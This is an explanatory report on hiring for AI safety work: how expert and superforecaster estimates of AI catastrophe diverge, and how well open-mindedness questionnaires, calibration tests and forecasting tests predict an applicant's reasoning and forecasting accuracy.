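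The questions that mattered most to one group often mattered little to the other. If three out of five named alignment researchers halved their estimates by 2030, the median concerned participant's estimate would fall from 25% to 6%, and the median skeptic's wouldn't change. The most informative question for the skeptics was whether superforecasters would become much more worried. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that if people whose reasoning you trust change their minds, they have probably seen evidence that would persuade you too. This explanation is kinder than comparing the skeptics to Owen, who waits to hear from the researcher he admires.

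These differences reflected broader views about how to predict anything. Skeptics tended to think that the world usually changes slowly and that theories about complicated events usually turn out to be wrong. Concerned participants were more willing to rely on an argument with several steps, and they pointed out that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal to others. Similarly, people in the tournament who gave higher estimates of the risk from AI had also tended to give higher ones for nuclear weapons and pandemics.

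One participant noticed that skeptics multiplied the probabilities of things that would have to go wrong for a catastrophe, while concerned people multiplied the probabilities of things that would have to go right for survival. If a catastrophe needs five independent failures, each with a one-in-four chance, its probability is 0.25⁵, or about 0.1%. If survival needs three independent successes, each with a 93% chance, its probability is 0.93³, or about 80%, which leaves a 20% chance of catastrophe. The inputs are invented, but the results are close to the two groups' medians, and neither calculation contains a mistake. The two sides disagree about which list describes the world and whether its items are independent.

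### Where forecasts stood by late 2026

The institute now also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The 277 experts who answered its second survey in 2025 were computer scientists, economists, people in industry and staff of policy think tanks, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025). They are a broader group than the tournament's AI experts, but they are also divided. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) attributes about half of the variation in forecasts to disagreement among experts.

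Superforecasters have since raised their forecasts of AI's impact. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares forecasts of AI's impact by 2040 made in summer 2025 with those made in April and May 2026. The panel used a ten-level scale on which credit cards are a 7, electricity is an 8 and agriculture is a 9. Superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and experts' from 7.86 to 8.06, which halved the gap between them. Superforecasters also expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time by 2028, while experts expected this by 2030.

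The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the panel's forecasts from May 19 to June 10, 2026. The median superforecaster gave a 70% chance, higher than the median expert's 62%, that by 2050 AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. The experts' forecasts of a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity depended on how quickly AI improves by 2030.

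| Median expert's estimate of an AI catastrophe | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% |

So if progress is slow, the median expert gives the same 1% by 2050 as Farida, and would fail the one-in-ten screen even if progress is rapid. (The panel counted any catastrophe directly caused by AI, which is slightly different from an AI escaping control.)

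AI has already progressed faster than some of the panel's forecasts. In 2025 the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by 2040, and a 20% chance by 2030, according to AIgazine's *LEAP Experts Forecast 18% of Work Hours AI-Assisted by 2030*. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a solution to one of these problems, on the equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours, Live Science reported that month in "Why would you ruin your career?". In spring 2026 the median expert also predicted that by the end of the year AI would complete software tasks of up to 3.4 hours with 80% success. METR measured a model at 3.1 hours before the survey closed. By December, AI agents were often finishing software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

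The mathematics result alone doesn't show that the experts were badly calibrated, but it is in the same direction as the errors in the 2022 tournament. It also makes the panel's slow scenario, in which AI is only a capable assistant to human workers, look out of date. The rapid scenario, however, also requires AI to match the best people at physical tasks.

Faster AI progress may not bring the two groups closer to agreement. The 2023 participants estimated the chance that AI would solve new mathematical problems by 2030. The skeptics put it at 20% and the concerned group at 10%, and neither group expected the answer to change their estimate of the risk much.

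### From the next two years to the next century

Nobody has a track record of forecasting 75 years ahead, and most evidence that some people forecast better than others comes from geopolitical questions answered within two years. In one large comparison of superforecasters with other participants, the average question stayed open for 214 days. Rosenberg and colleagues cite a study in which experts forecasting 25 years ahead still beat simple extrapolation on some kinds of question, but were much less accurate than over shorter periods.

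Rare events make the problem worse. Two forecasters might each assess a long list of separate dangers, one giving every danger a 0.38% chance and the other 3%, the same as the medians for extinction from AI. Each danger that fails to materialize favors the lower estimate by 0.9962 to 0.97, or about 1.03 to 1. About 112 non-events in a row would favor the first forecaster by 20 to 1. Extinction from AI is a single event, so it can't provide a series like this, and nobody could score the forecasts if it happened.

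Short-range accuracy may also come from a habit that doesn't help with long-range questions about AI risk. In the tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat a simple rule that nothing would change, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen. Someone who expects little to change will do well on such questions and will also give a low estimate for an AI catastrophe. But the two camps disagree about whether AI is an exception to that rule, so a high score earned this way can't show which camp is right.

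Some other forecasters with excellent records are more worried. Commenters on the tournament pointed to Samotsvety, a forecasting group whose estimates of AI risk were far higher than those of the tournament's superforecasters. The two groups answered different sets of questions, and one commenter warned that a handful of successful forecasters is a small sample whose members may share a community's views. Still, the disagreement means that an employer can't rely on "what the best forecasters think" without first choosing which forecasters to count.

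The way a question is asked can change the estimate. In a survey of the public that accompanied the tournament, people who answered in odds instead of percentages gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower. An institute employee thought this affected the tournament's participants less, since experts had mostly formed their views beforehand and superforecasters are used to probabilities. A critic replied that an effect a thousand times smaller would still matter. It could also matter to an employer with a belief screen, because an applicant might pass if the form asks for a percentage and fail if it asks for "one in how many".

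The next large batch of tournament questions will have answers in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists, which superforecasters gave a 1% chance and experts 9%. The answers will show whether the forecasters who were more accurate over eight years tend to share any particular view of long-term risk, though forecasts for 2100 will still have seventy years to run.

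### Stubbornness or weak evidence

People who barely change their forecasts after eight weeks of argument are sometimes right, not stubborn. To go from a 0.1% to a 20% probability of catastrophe, a skeptic would need evidence about 250 times more likely in a world headed for catastrophe than in one that isn't. A good argument that they have already considered is far weaker evidence than that. The participants discussed the question at length but got very little new information about what AI would do.

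Someone with a low estimate of the risk also can't consistently expect to raise it much. If their estimate is 0.1%, they can think there is at most a 10% chance that it will later reach 1%, because that possibility alone accounts for the whole 0.1%. A skeptic who doesn't expect to change their estimate much may therefore just be reasoning consistently.

Ignorance of each other's arguments is also a poor explanation for the gap between the two groups. When asked for the other side's best arguments, each group gave a list close to the one the other side had written itself. A few participants did complain of being misunderstood, and people can repeat an argument without fully appreciating why others find it convincing.

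There is some evidence that both groups were stubborn. Each trusted its own members far more than its opponents, although the later scores from the tournament give little reason to think that either kind of forecaster is more reliable. If two equally reliable people disagree, each should usually give the other's view some weight, but it is hard to say how much. Even if a skeptic and a concerned participant agreed to average their forecasts, they could disagree about which method to use. Averaging 0.12% and 20% directly gives about 10%, while taking the geometric mean of their odds gives about 1.7%.

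People were also bad at predicting how their own views would change. The concerned group had often said that new AI policies wouldn't affect their estimates much, but several later lowered them because policymakers had started paying attention. Participants also considered how they would estimate the risk of existential catastrophe if AI caused two deadly incidents by 2030, the second worse than the first. After about ten minutes' thought, the concerned group's median estimate was 37%. After about an hour on a fuller version of the question, it was 17%, lower than their starting estimate. An applicant who can say what would change their mind has thought about the question, but may still respond differently when it happens.

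A better test is how people respond to new evidence. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament underestimated AI progress more than the experts did, and by spring 2026 the superforecasters on the panel had raised their expectations of AI's impact by about twice as much as the experts had. The two groups of superforecasters are not all the same people, and the panel's scale measures impact, not danger. Still, this is roughly how open-minded skeptics would behave, and an employer who had rejected them in 2022 for their low estimates would not have seen them change their minds.

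## Questionnaires on open-mindedness and intellectual humility

An employer usually can't wait four years to see whether an applicant's forecasts follow the evidence. Asking applicants how they treat evidence is much faster, and psychologists have written questionnaires for this. One of the most widely used is a measure of *actively open-minded thinking*, the habit of looking for evidence against one's own view and weighing it fairly.

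### How the scale works

The scale has several versions. The one used in *The role of actively open-minded thinking in information acquisition, accuracy, and calibration* (Haran, Ritov and Mellers, 2013) has seven statements, which people rate from 1 (completely disagree) to 7 (completely agree). Agreeing that people ought to take account of evidence against their beliefs counts toward open-mindedness, while agreeing that intuition is the best guide to decisions, or that it is weak to change one's mind, counts against it. The scorer subtracts ratings of statements that count against open-mindedness from 8, so a 2 becomes a 6, and then averages the points for all seven statements.

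Most of the statements are about how people should think, and someone can endorse a standard without following it. The scale's reference page, UBC Sauder's *Actively Open-Minded Thinking Beliefs (AOT)*, describes it as a measure of whether people believe this kind of thinking is good. Owen may sincerely agree that people should revise their beliefs when new information arrives, but he revises his own to match whatever the researcher he admires publishes next. An employer that used this scale would still be screening applicants for a belief, though one about good reasoning instead of AI.

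The short version is not very reliable. Psychologists usually report reliability as *Cronbach's alpha*, which is close to 1 when people who score high on one statement also score high on the rest, and close to 0 when their answers are unrelated. Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, found an alpha of 0.65 among 743 forecasters, whose scores averaged 5.91 with a standard deviation of 0.6. The measurement error therefore has a standard deviation of 0.6 × √(1 − 0.65), or about 0.35, for one person's score, and about 0.5 for the gap between two people's scores. If Ruth scores 6.3 and Farida 5.8, the gap is no bigger than an employer should expect from error alone.

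Later studies found similar values. *Can science fiction engagement predict identification with all humanity?* (2022) reports an alpha of 0.61 for the seven statements, which rose to 0.66 when the researchers dropped two of them. The dropped statements, about considering contrary evidence and revising beliefs, are the closest to openness to updating. A 2025 survey about genome-edited food, *The role of actively open-minded thinking*, used another version of the scale and found 0.70 among Americans and 0.62 among Swiss participants.

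A longer questionnaire improves reliability. Stanovich and Toplak (2023), in *Actively Open-Minded Thinking and Its Measurement*, recommend a 13-statement version and estimate its alpha at 0.84, based on answers to 12 of the statements. Much of the improvement comes from length, since going from seven statements to twelve equally good ones would by itself raise alpha from 0.65 to about 0.76.

### Scores and forecasting accuracy

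Haran and colleagues ran three online studies to see whether high scorers make better estimates. In the first, 183 people looked at a jumble of objects for four seconds at a time, as often as they liked. They then said which kind of object was most common and gave a range they were 80% sure contained the total number. High scorers did better at both tasks, largely because they took more looks before answering. In another study, 200 people predicted the winners of ten old football games and could ask for up to ten facts about each. High scorers asked for more facts and did better on the six games the favorite won.

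The remaining study fixed how many times each of 220 people saw the objects, and scores did not predict how well they did. High scorers therefore seem to gather more information without making better use of it. These people had no earlier opinion about the objects, so the study didn't measure how well they revise one. Extra information can also mislead. On the four football games that the underdog won, high scorers again asked for more facts but did no better than low scorers, and perhaps slightly worse.

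Mellers and colleagues used a harder test, the accuracy of 743 forecasters in a tournament that a US intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2013. The tournament had 199 questions about world events, such as whether Bashar al-Assad would still be president of Syria on a certain date. The correlation between the forecasters' open-mindedness scores and their accuracy was 0.10.

Suppose an employer compares two randomly chosen applicants. If questionnaire scores and forecasting accuracy both follow bell curves and have a correlation of *r*, the higher scorer is also the better forecaster with probability 0.5 + arcsin(*r*)/π. For a correlation of 0.10, that is 53%, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

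| Study | Task | Correlation with score | How often the higher scorer of two would do better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haran and colleagues (183 people) | Naming the most common object | 0.18 | 56% |
| Haran and colleagues (183 people) | Giving ranges that contain the right number | 0.28 | 59% |
| Haran and colleagues (200 people) | Predicting games that the favorite won | 0.21 | 57% |
| Mellers and colleagues (743 people) | Forecasting world events | 0.10 | 53% |

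The first three percentages are rough, because those tasks had only a few possible results and many pairs of people would tie. The last one is the most relevant to AI safety, since it comes from real forecasts over two years. It might be higher in the general population, because the forecasters were well educated and mostly scored high on open-mindedness, and a correlation tends to shrink when people differ little. But applicants for AI safety jobs probably differ little too.

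Other information predicted forecasting accuracy better than open-mindedness scores did. Of two people, the one who scored higher on a set of intelligence tests would forecast better about 57% of the time. The one who revised their forecasts more often would forecast better about 66% of the time (a correlation of 0.49), but an employer can observe this only by having applicants make forecasts. Once Mellers and colleagues accounted for intelligence, political knowledge, training and teamwork, open-mindedness scores no longer improved the prediction significantly, although they still had a small effect in a more elaborate model.

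### Rating one's own humility

Intellectual humility means recognizing that one's beliefs may be wrong. It is compatible with confidence, so Ruth can be fairly sure of her 30% without thinking that everyone who disagrees is a fool. A 22-statement scale by the psychologists Elizabeth Krumrei-Mancuso and Steven Rouse covers, among other things, whether people would revise an important belief in response to new information and whether they feel attacked when someone disagrees with them. As with the other scale, people rate how much they agree with each statement, and the scorer reverses the answers to statements that describe a lack of humility.

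Self-ratings are an awkward way to measure intellectual humility, because arrogant people may not realize they are arrogant and humble people may be reluctant to call themselves humble. A former manager could rate the applicant on the same statements, and an interviewer could ask about any large differences. But the manager's ratings may mostly reflect an overall impression of the applicant, as the MATS mentors' ratings did.

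### Statements that counted against religious people

Stanovich and Toplak discovered that an open-mindedness scale they had worked on for years partly measured something else. In 1999, Stanovich and other colleagues had added nine statements about whether people should change their beliefs in response to evidence. Much later, he and Toplak noticed that other researchers were finding correlations of −0.58 to −0.70 between open-mindedness and religiosity, while their own studies consistently found −0.25 to −0.40. The stronger correlations came from short versions of the scale, in which at least half of the statements were about revising beliefs, compared with 24% to 30% in Stanovich and Toplak's versions.

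The word "belief" in a questionnaire may skew the scores, because religious and secular people may interpret it differently. A religious person may take it to mean faith in God, which evidence won't easily change. A secular person may think of something trivial, like which supermarket has the better deli counter, and readily agree that beliefs should follow the evidence. The secular person then gets a higher score, even if they would be just as stubborn about their vote in the last presidential election.

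An experiment supported this explanation by showing that the word "belief" affected very religious people differently. When other researchers replaced "belief" with "opinion", the correlation with religious belief weakened from −0.42 to −0.20. Stanovich and Toplak published their finding in 2019, and Stanovich told The College Fix that he wanted to publish it quickly to correct a possible error in research he had helped create.

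Four of the seven statements that Haran and colleagues used include the word "beliefs". If a devout applicant thought of her faith and answered each of those four one point less open-mindedly, her average score would drop by 4/7, or 0.57. That is nearly a full standard deviation among the forecasters whom Mellers and colleagues studied, yet she might be just as willing as other applicants to change her mind about AI.

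The people who wrote the statements were all secular. Stanovich and Toplak think they would have spotted the problem sooner if secular people had scored low, and that a lab with more varied views might have avoided it. This is a well-documented example of what Cremer called a "mute" assumption, and it lasted about twenty years in a group that specialized in studying open-mindedness.

An AI safety organization that wrote its own questionnaire could easily repeat the mistake. A statement like "I take arguments about human extinction seriously" obviously favors people who believe in AI risk. The problem with "I would give up my most important opinion about AI if someone made a good case against it" is harder to see. Ruth might hesitate to agree because she has built her career on her opinion, while someone whose most important opinion about AI is that one chatbot writes better emails than another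 could agree at once.

### Why high scorers still favor their own side

*Myside bias* is the tendency to judge evidence and arguments more favorably when they support what one already believes. An employer who wants open-minded staff presumably wants people with less of this bias. Scores for actively open-minded thinking predict many other kinds of good reasoning. Stanovich and Toplak report that scores on a 30-statement version of the questionnaire correlated with all 20 parts of a broad test of rational thinking, and improved on predictions from cognitive ability alone for 17 of them. High scorers are also less superstitious and less inclined to believe conspiracy theories.

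But the scores don't predict myside bias. When researchers ask people to list arguments on a public issue, most people list more for their own side than for the other, and high scorers do this about as much as low scorers. Studies in which people judged the strength of arguments had similar results. One study found that liberals and conservatives with high scores disagreed more about climate change than those with low scores, though a later study didn't replicate this.

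Stanovich and Toplak call the result disconcerting, because avoiding myside bias is close to the definition of the trait. High scorers are better at setting aside ordinary knowledge. For example, they are more likely to notice that "all living things need water; roses need water; therefore roses are living things" is a bad argument with a true conclusion. But Stanovich and Toplak suggest that it is much harder to set aside convictions, which involve people's emotions and values and which no simple observation can settle.

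Beliefs about AI catastrophe are often convictions of this kind. Some people have given up careers because of them, and others find them embarrassing or insulting. Stanovich and Toplak also report that people who show a lot of myside bias on one subject don't tend to show a lot on another, but that some beliefs reliably produce more of it than others. If that holds for AI risk, an employer can't avoid the bias by hiring generally open-minded people. It would do better to employ both Ruth and Farida, since they would at least be biased in different directions.

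Some myside bias is defensible. A person with good grounds for a belief should be suspicious of a study that contradicts it, just as a chemist should suspect the equipment before giving up the periodic table. Stanovich and Toplak accept that this can be rational. They recommend giving people contrary evidence about a specific belief and seeing how they respond, which requires a performance test. A questionnaire can't show whether an applicant's grounds are good enough to justify the suspicion.

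### Answers that people give to win a job

*Faking* means presenting oneself in an assessment as having more of a desired trait than one has. Job applicants have much more reason to fake open-mindedness than Haran's participants, who had little reason to because they were answering for fifty cents and the chance of a small prize.

The most direct evidence comes from people who answer the same personality test twice, once as applicants and once with little at stake. Hu and Connelly's 2021 meta-analysis, *Faking by actual applicants on personality tests*, combined 20 such studies and found that people gave moderately more flattering answers as applicants. ITB Academic Tests' *Does faking make personality assessments useless in higher education admissions?* (2026) gives the shift as about 0.44 standard deviations for extraversion and 0.59 for conscientiousness.

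A shift of 0.59 would move a typical applicant from the 50th percentile of honest answers to about the 72nd. If everyone shifted by the same amount, their order wouldn't change. But Hogrefe, a test publisher, points out that some people don't fake at all and others fake to different degrees. If Farida were a typical applicant and answered honestly while everyone else shifted by 0.59, she would fall from the 50th percentile to about the 28th, so an employer that wanted candid staff would be penalizing her for candor. Weissenbacher, Jud and Krammer (2025), in *Testing personality in student selection*, found that only personal characteristics predicted faking among candidates for teacher training, so who fakes may depend more on the person than on the circumstances.

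Two recent meta-analyses examined how much worse personality tests predict performance when people want to look good. *Evaluating the Impact of Faking on the Criterion-Related Validity of Personality Assessments* (Speer, Delacruz and colleagues, 2025) compared 80 pairs of samples, one honest and one motivated to impress. In 55 pairs, an experimenter told people how to respond, and in the other 25, the motivated people were real applicants. The tests kept 64% to 72% of their predictive power. *Personality Test Validity Differs Between Low-Stakes and High-Stakes Employment Settings* (Loy, Christiansen and colleagues, 2025) found a bigger loss. In matched studies, the correlation between scores and performance was 0.27 when little was at stake and 0.12 when a job was. With correlations of that size, the higher scorer of two people would perform better about 59% of the time in the first case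 and 54% in the second.

These results are for general personality tests, so the loss could be different for open-mindedness or humility. It is probably not much smaller, because almost anyone can guess what a research organization wants to hear about changing one's mind. The forecasters already averaged 5.91 out of 7 with no job at stake, so if applicants inflate their answers, many will score close to 7 and an employer won't be able to tell them apart.

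Applicants might also use generative AI to fake their answers, and applicants for AI safety jobs are likely to know how. In *Faking on personality assessments in high-stakes settings*, Dunlop, Xia and Anglim (2025) name generative AI as a possible tool for faking, but they conclude that personality tests remain useful despite faking.

### Forced-choice questionnaires

A forced-choice questionnaire makes applicants choose between statements that sound equally good, so they can't claim them all. For example, they might have to say whether "I look for evidence against my views" or "I finish what I start" describes them better, instead of rating how willing they are to change their minds.

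Forced-choice tests can work well against faking. *Does Forcing Reduce Faking?* (2019), a meta-analysis, found that scores on these tests rose by only 0.06 standard deviations overall when more was at stake, but rose more for traits that mattered to the job. Applicants who have read Coefficient Giving's published values know that openness matters to the organization, and can choose the open-minded statement every time.

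In a purely *ipsative* test, choosing one trait always takes points from another, so everyone gets the same total. The scores can show that Ruth is more open-minded than she is persistent, but an employer needs to know whether she is more open-minded than Owen. Quasi-ipsative tests let totals vary somewhat, which makes it easier to compare people.

Researchers disagree about whether more ipsative tests resist faking better. Martínez and Salgado (2021), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Faking Resistance of Forced-Choice Personality Inventories*, found that faking raised conscientiousness scores by 0.49 standard deviations on quasi-ipsative tests and 1.27 on ipsative ones. They also found less faking among real applicants than in experiments, so experimental results may overestimate the problem. Chawota (2026), in *It's All Relative*, found instead that more ipsative tests resisted score inflation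 better but measured the intended traits less well. One way to make a test less ipsative is to include some choices where one statement sounds better than the other, but those choices are the easiest to fake.

### Research and hiring

A researcher can learn a lot from scores that are too imprecise to choose between two people. The measurement error of 0.35 in one person's score shrinks to 0.035 in the average of a hundred people. With 743 forecasters, even a correlation of 0.10 is good evidence that open-mindedness is related to accuracy. Participants who have nothing to gain are also more likely to answer honestly.

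An employer has to judge individuals, and these scores would help it very little. If it hired the tenth of its applicants with the highest open-mindedness scores, and the correlation with forecasting accuracy were 0.10, the people hired would average about 0.18 standard deviations above the mean for all applicants in accuracy, or roughly the 57th percentile. If faking weakened the correlation as much as it did in the two recent meta-analyses, the advantage would be between 0.08 and 0.13 standard deviations. To get this advantage, the employer would have to reject nine-tenths of its applicants based on a few minutes of self-description.

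An employer could still use a questionnaire for research on its own staff. For example, it could give the questionnaire to people after hiring them, keep their answers anonymous to managers, and compare their scores with their later forecasts. Even a strong relationship between scores and forecasts wouldn't justify using the questionnaire on applicants. Loy and colleagues recommend treating evidence from low-stakes settings as provisional until an employer has results from people who were trying to get the job.

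## Tests of calibration, updating and forecasting

A performance test gives applicants questions that have answers and scores their responses. This removes most of the faking that spoils questionnaires, where an applicant can agree that people should revise their beliefs without ever revising their own. Applicants can't score 80% on a performance test just by claiming to be right that often, though those who take it at home can now get the answers from an AI model.

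### What a Brier score adds together

The usual score for probability forecasts is the *Brier score*. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25, and someone who is always certain and always wrong scores 1.

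The score gives applicants a reason to be honest. An applicant who thinks an event is 70% likely and reports 70% can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7², or 0.21. Reporting 100% would worsen the expected score to 0.30, and reporting 50% would worsen it to 0.25. But this incentive only works on people who want the best average score. An applicant who has to finish first out of 500 may do better to gamble on extreme probabilities, because a few lucky gamblers will probably beat everyone who was honest.

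Statisticians split the Brier score into three parts:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

Calibration error and resolution are calculated from forecasts grouped by stated probability. *Calibration error* is the average squared gap between each group's stated probability and how often the events in that group happened. *Resolution* is the average squared gap between how often events happened in each group and how often they happened overall, so it is high when a forecaster can tell likely events from unlikely ones. Larger groups count for more in both averages. *Uncertainty* is the overall frequency multiplied by one minus itself. It depends only on the questions, so it is the same for everyone who answers them.

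Suppose three forecasters predict the weather for 100 days in the city described earlier, where it rains on three days in ten.

| What the forecaster says | What happens | Calibration error | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% every day | Rain on 30 of 100 days | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 60% on 40 days, 10% on the other 60 | Rain on 24 of the 40 and 6 of the 60 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
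| 90% on the same 40 days, 0% on the other 60 | Rain on 24 of the 40 and 6 of the 60 | 0.042 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.192 |

The forecaster who always gives the base rate of 30% as the chance of rain has perfect calibration but no resolution. The one who says either 90% or 0% is badly overconfident but still gets a better Brier score, because the forecasts separate wet days from dry ones. Ranking applicants by Brier score would therefore favor the overconfident forecaster, while ranking them by calibration error would favor the one who always says 30%. An employer that wants calibrated and knowledgeable staff has to look at both calibration and resolution.

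### How many questions a calibration test needs

Suppose applicants answer 20 questions and say they are 90% sure of each answer, and the employer rejects anyone who gets 16 or fewer right. A perfectly calibrated applicant would get 18 right on average, but would be rejected about 13% of the time by bad luck. An overconfident applicant who is really right only 80% of the time would pass about 41% of the time.

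The same proportion as 16 out of 20 is 160 out of 200. On a 200-question test, the perfectly calibrated applicant would score that low less than once in 50,000 attempts, so the employer could set a stricter pass mark with little risk of failing that applicant.

| How often the applicant is right when 90% sure | Chance of passing with 20 questions (17 or more right) | Chance of passing with 200 questions (171 or more right) |
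|---|---|---|
| 90% | 87% | 98% |
| 85% | 65% | 47% |
| 80% | 41% | 3% |

The longer test separates perfect calibration from serious overconfidence very well. But it is still only about as accurate as a coin toss for someone who is right 85% of the time, which is ordinary overconfidence.

Real tests need even more questions, because people are not 90% sure of everything. If applicants spread 200 answers evenly over five levels of confidence, the employer has only 40 answers at each level. It can pool the levels by comparing an applicant's average confidence with the overall proportion of right answers, but then overconfidence at one level can cancel out underconfidence at another. At half a minute per question, 200 questions take an hour and forty minutes. The tournament that Mellers and colleagues studied collected more than 150,000 forecasts from 743 people, or about 200 each. But it took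 two years, and many forecasts were revisions of earlier ones.

The difficulty of the questions also affects how well calibrated an applicant looks. *Bayesian Overconfidence*, which includes an experiment with trivia quizzes, explains that people tend to overestimate how well they did on difficult tasks and underestimate how well they did on easy ones. Ruth could therefore seem overconfident to an employer with a hard quiz and too modest to one with an easy quiz. Koriat (2018) discusses a related criticism, that people looked badly calibrated in some studies only because the researchers had chosen unrepresentative questions. An employer can avoid part of this problem by giving all applicants the same questions and comparing them only with one another.

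### Revising a probability step by step

Psychologists test updating with bags of colored chips. *Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests* (Merkle, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) used an easy and a hard version of a task that goes back to a 1966 experiment by Phillips and Edwards. In a typical version, the examiner shows the applicant two bags, one with 70 red chips and 30 blue ones, and the other with 30 red and 70 blue. The examiner picks a bag by tossing a coin and doesn't say which it is, so the applicant should start with a 50% probability that it's the mostly red bag.

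The examiner then draws a chip, shows it and puts it back. After each draw, the applicant states a new probability that the bag is the mostly red one. A red chip is 7/3 times as likely to come from that bag, so the odds go from 1:1 to 7:3, a probability of 70%. A second red chip raises the odds to 49:9, or about 84%, and a blue chip after that returns the probability to 70%. The examiner scores how far the applicant's probabilities are from the correct ones.

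People tend to update too little, which psychologists call conservatism. After eight red chips and four blue ones, the odds that they came from the mostly red bag are (7/3)⁴, or about 30 to 1, so the right answer is 97%. Someone who says 75% has treated the chips as favoring that bag by only 3 to 1.

The task takes about six minutes and gives fairly consistent results. In a study of 170 people, Merkle and colleagues found a correlation of 0.75 between scores on the easy and hard versions. But it leaves out the hardest part of updating on evidence about AI, which is deciding how strong the evidence is. In the task, the contents of the bags determine that, so Ruth and Farida could agree about every chip and still disagree about what a new test result implies. Applicants also have no long-held beliefs about the bags, so the task can't show whether they would update against a conviction.

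### Questions that have no answer

*Leveraging metacognitive ability to improve crowd accuracy via impossible questions* (2021) describes a test of whether people recognize when they don't know something. Participants choose which questions to answer and which to skip. Some questions have no correct answer, and the measure is how often a person skips those. For example, an examiner might ask in which year two countries signed a treaty that never existed. An applicant who writes "1743" instead of skipping the question has failed to notice their own ignorance.

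Someone who skipped every question would get a perfect score on this measure, so the test also needs ordinary questions. The version Merkle and colleagues used gives one score for the impossible questions and two for the ordinary ones: the proportion of right answers and how well the person's confidence matched that proportion.

This is a clever way to catch bluffing, which is a real problem in research jobs, but it is a narrow test. Owen would skip the treaty question because he readily admits when he doesn't know something and leaves it to others. An applicant who has heard of the test can pass by skipping whatever looks unfamiliar, so an employer could probably use it for only a few hiring rounds.

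### The Forecasting Proficiency Test

The Forecasting Research Institute developed a general test for finding good forecasters without running a tournament. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* reports that the test takes one hour and explains 75% of the variance in how accurately people forecast a wide range of events. The test combines real forecasting questions with cognitive tasks, including ones on Bayesian reasoning and sensitivity to base rates.

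In the study behind the test, 1,194 people took seven weekly surveys. *Measuring Forecasting Proficiency*, by Setti, Feuerstahler and colleagues, describes 32 forecasting questions on finance, politics, technology, energy and other subjects. One asked for the value of the US dollar in Russian rubles on May 31, 2024, and another asked how much US food prices would rise over a year. Participants answered each question with five numbers. The first was a value they thought the outcome had a 5% chance of falling at or below, and the others were the values for 25%, 50%, 75% and 95%. Someone might answer the ruble question with 84, 88, 91, 94 and 101. The scoring rule penalizes each number for its distance from the outcome, with a larger penalty when the outcome lands far outside the range given.

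The 75% therefore refers to variation between people in how well they predict numbers like these a few weeks ahead. It does not mean that the test explains 75% of what makes a forecast right, or that a high scorer will be right 75% of the time. It corresponds to a correlation of about 0.87. At that correlation, if two people took the test, the one with the higher score would also be the more accurate forecaster about 83% of the time. The equivalent figure for a questionnaire on open-mindedness was 53% in the tournament that Mellers and colleagues studied.

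Much of that accuracy comes from using how well people did on some forecasts to predict how well they did on others. *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts* (Zhu, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) analyzed 1,147 of the participants, who were recruited online and aged 17 to 84. Accuracy in the three middle forecasting surveys explained 66% of the variance in accuracy in the first and last ones. This is strong evidence that forecasting skill is stable over several weeks. But an employer can't finish scoring forecasting questions on the day the applicant takes the test, because the questions don't have answers yet.

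Zhu and colleagues also compared two ways of asking. Participants answered some questions with the five numbers and others by dividing 100% among ranges, such as "less than 80" or "80 to 85" rubles. Participants' accuracy in the first survey correlated with their accuracy in the last at 0.58 for the five numbers but only 0.26 for the ranges. With six questions per form, Cronbach's alpha was between 0.54 and 0.76 for the five numbers and between 0.06 and 0.56 for the ranges.

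The scoring explains part of the difference. Zhu and colleagues found in simulations that when the outcome is about what everyone expected, people who divide 100% among ranges get similar scores whatever their skill. When the outcome is a surprise, only a poor forecaster who put a high probability on an unlikely range can get a perfect score. But the five-number format confused some people, who gave numbers that went down where they should have gone up, or that rose and then fell.

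An employer that simply asks applicants "How likely is this?" half a dozen times is using something close to the worse format. If it hired the top tenth of applicants on one such form, they would average about the 68th percentile on a retest with a retest correlation of 0.26, compared with about the 85th with a correlation of 0.58.

Superforecasters, who have proven forecasting records, have also taken the test. The top fifth of test-takers forecast about as accurately as superforecasters. Two-thirds of the superforecasters scored above the 75th percentile, so an employer that accepted only the top quarter would have rejected the other third.

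All these figures come from members of the public, who vary more than applicants for research jobs do. If applicants' scores were half as spread out as the participants', and the relationship between score and accuracy stayed the same, the test would explain about 43% of the variance instead of 75%. It would still be a far better predictor than most things an employer can learn in an hour.

### Choosing the next test from the last score

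Merkle and colleagues tried to cut the testing time by using only the cognitive tasks. They gave a set of these tasks to 170 people recruited on Facebook, who also made 15 forecasts. About eight months later, they gave the set to the 1,194 participants, who made 36 forecasts. None of the cognitive tasks required waiting for an outcome, so an employer could score them immediately.

Some of the most useful tasks were very short. One tests for *denominator neglect*, the tendency to look at the number of winning chances and overlook the total. A person with this tendency might prefer a 9-in-100 chance of a prize to a 1-in-10 chance. Another, the Cognitive Reflection Test, has questions with a tempting wrong answer. For instance, if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball, how much does the ball cost? Many people say 10 cents, but the answer is 5 cents.

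| What the 170 people completed | Median time | Correlation with forecasting accuracy | How often the higher scorer of two would forecast better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six of the quickest informative tests | 17 minutes | 0.61 | 71% |
| The same six and two longer tests of abstract reasoning | 38 minutes | 0.67 | 73% |
| All the tests | 103 minutes | 0.70 | 75% |

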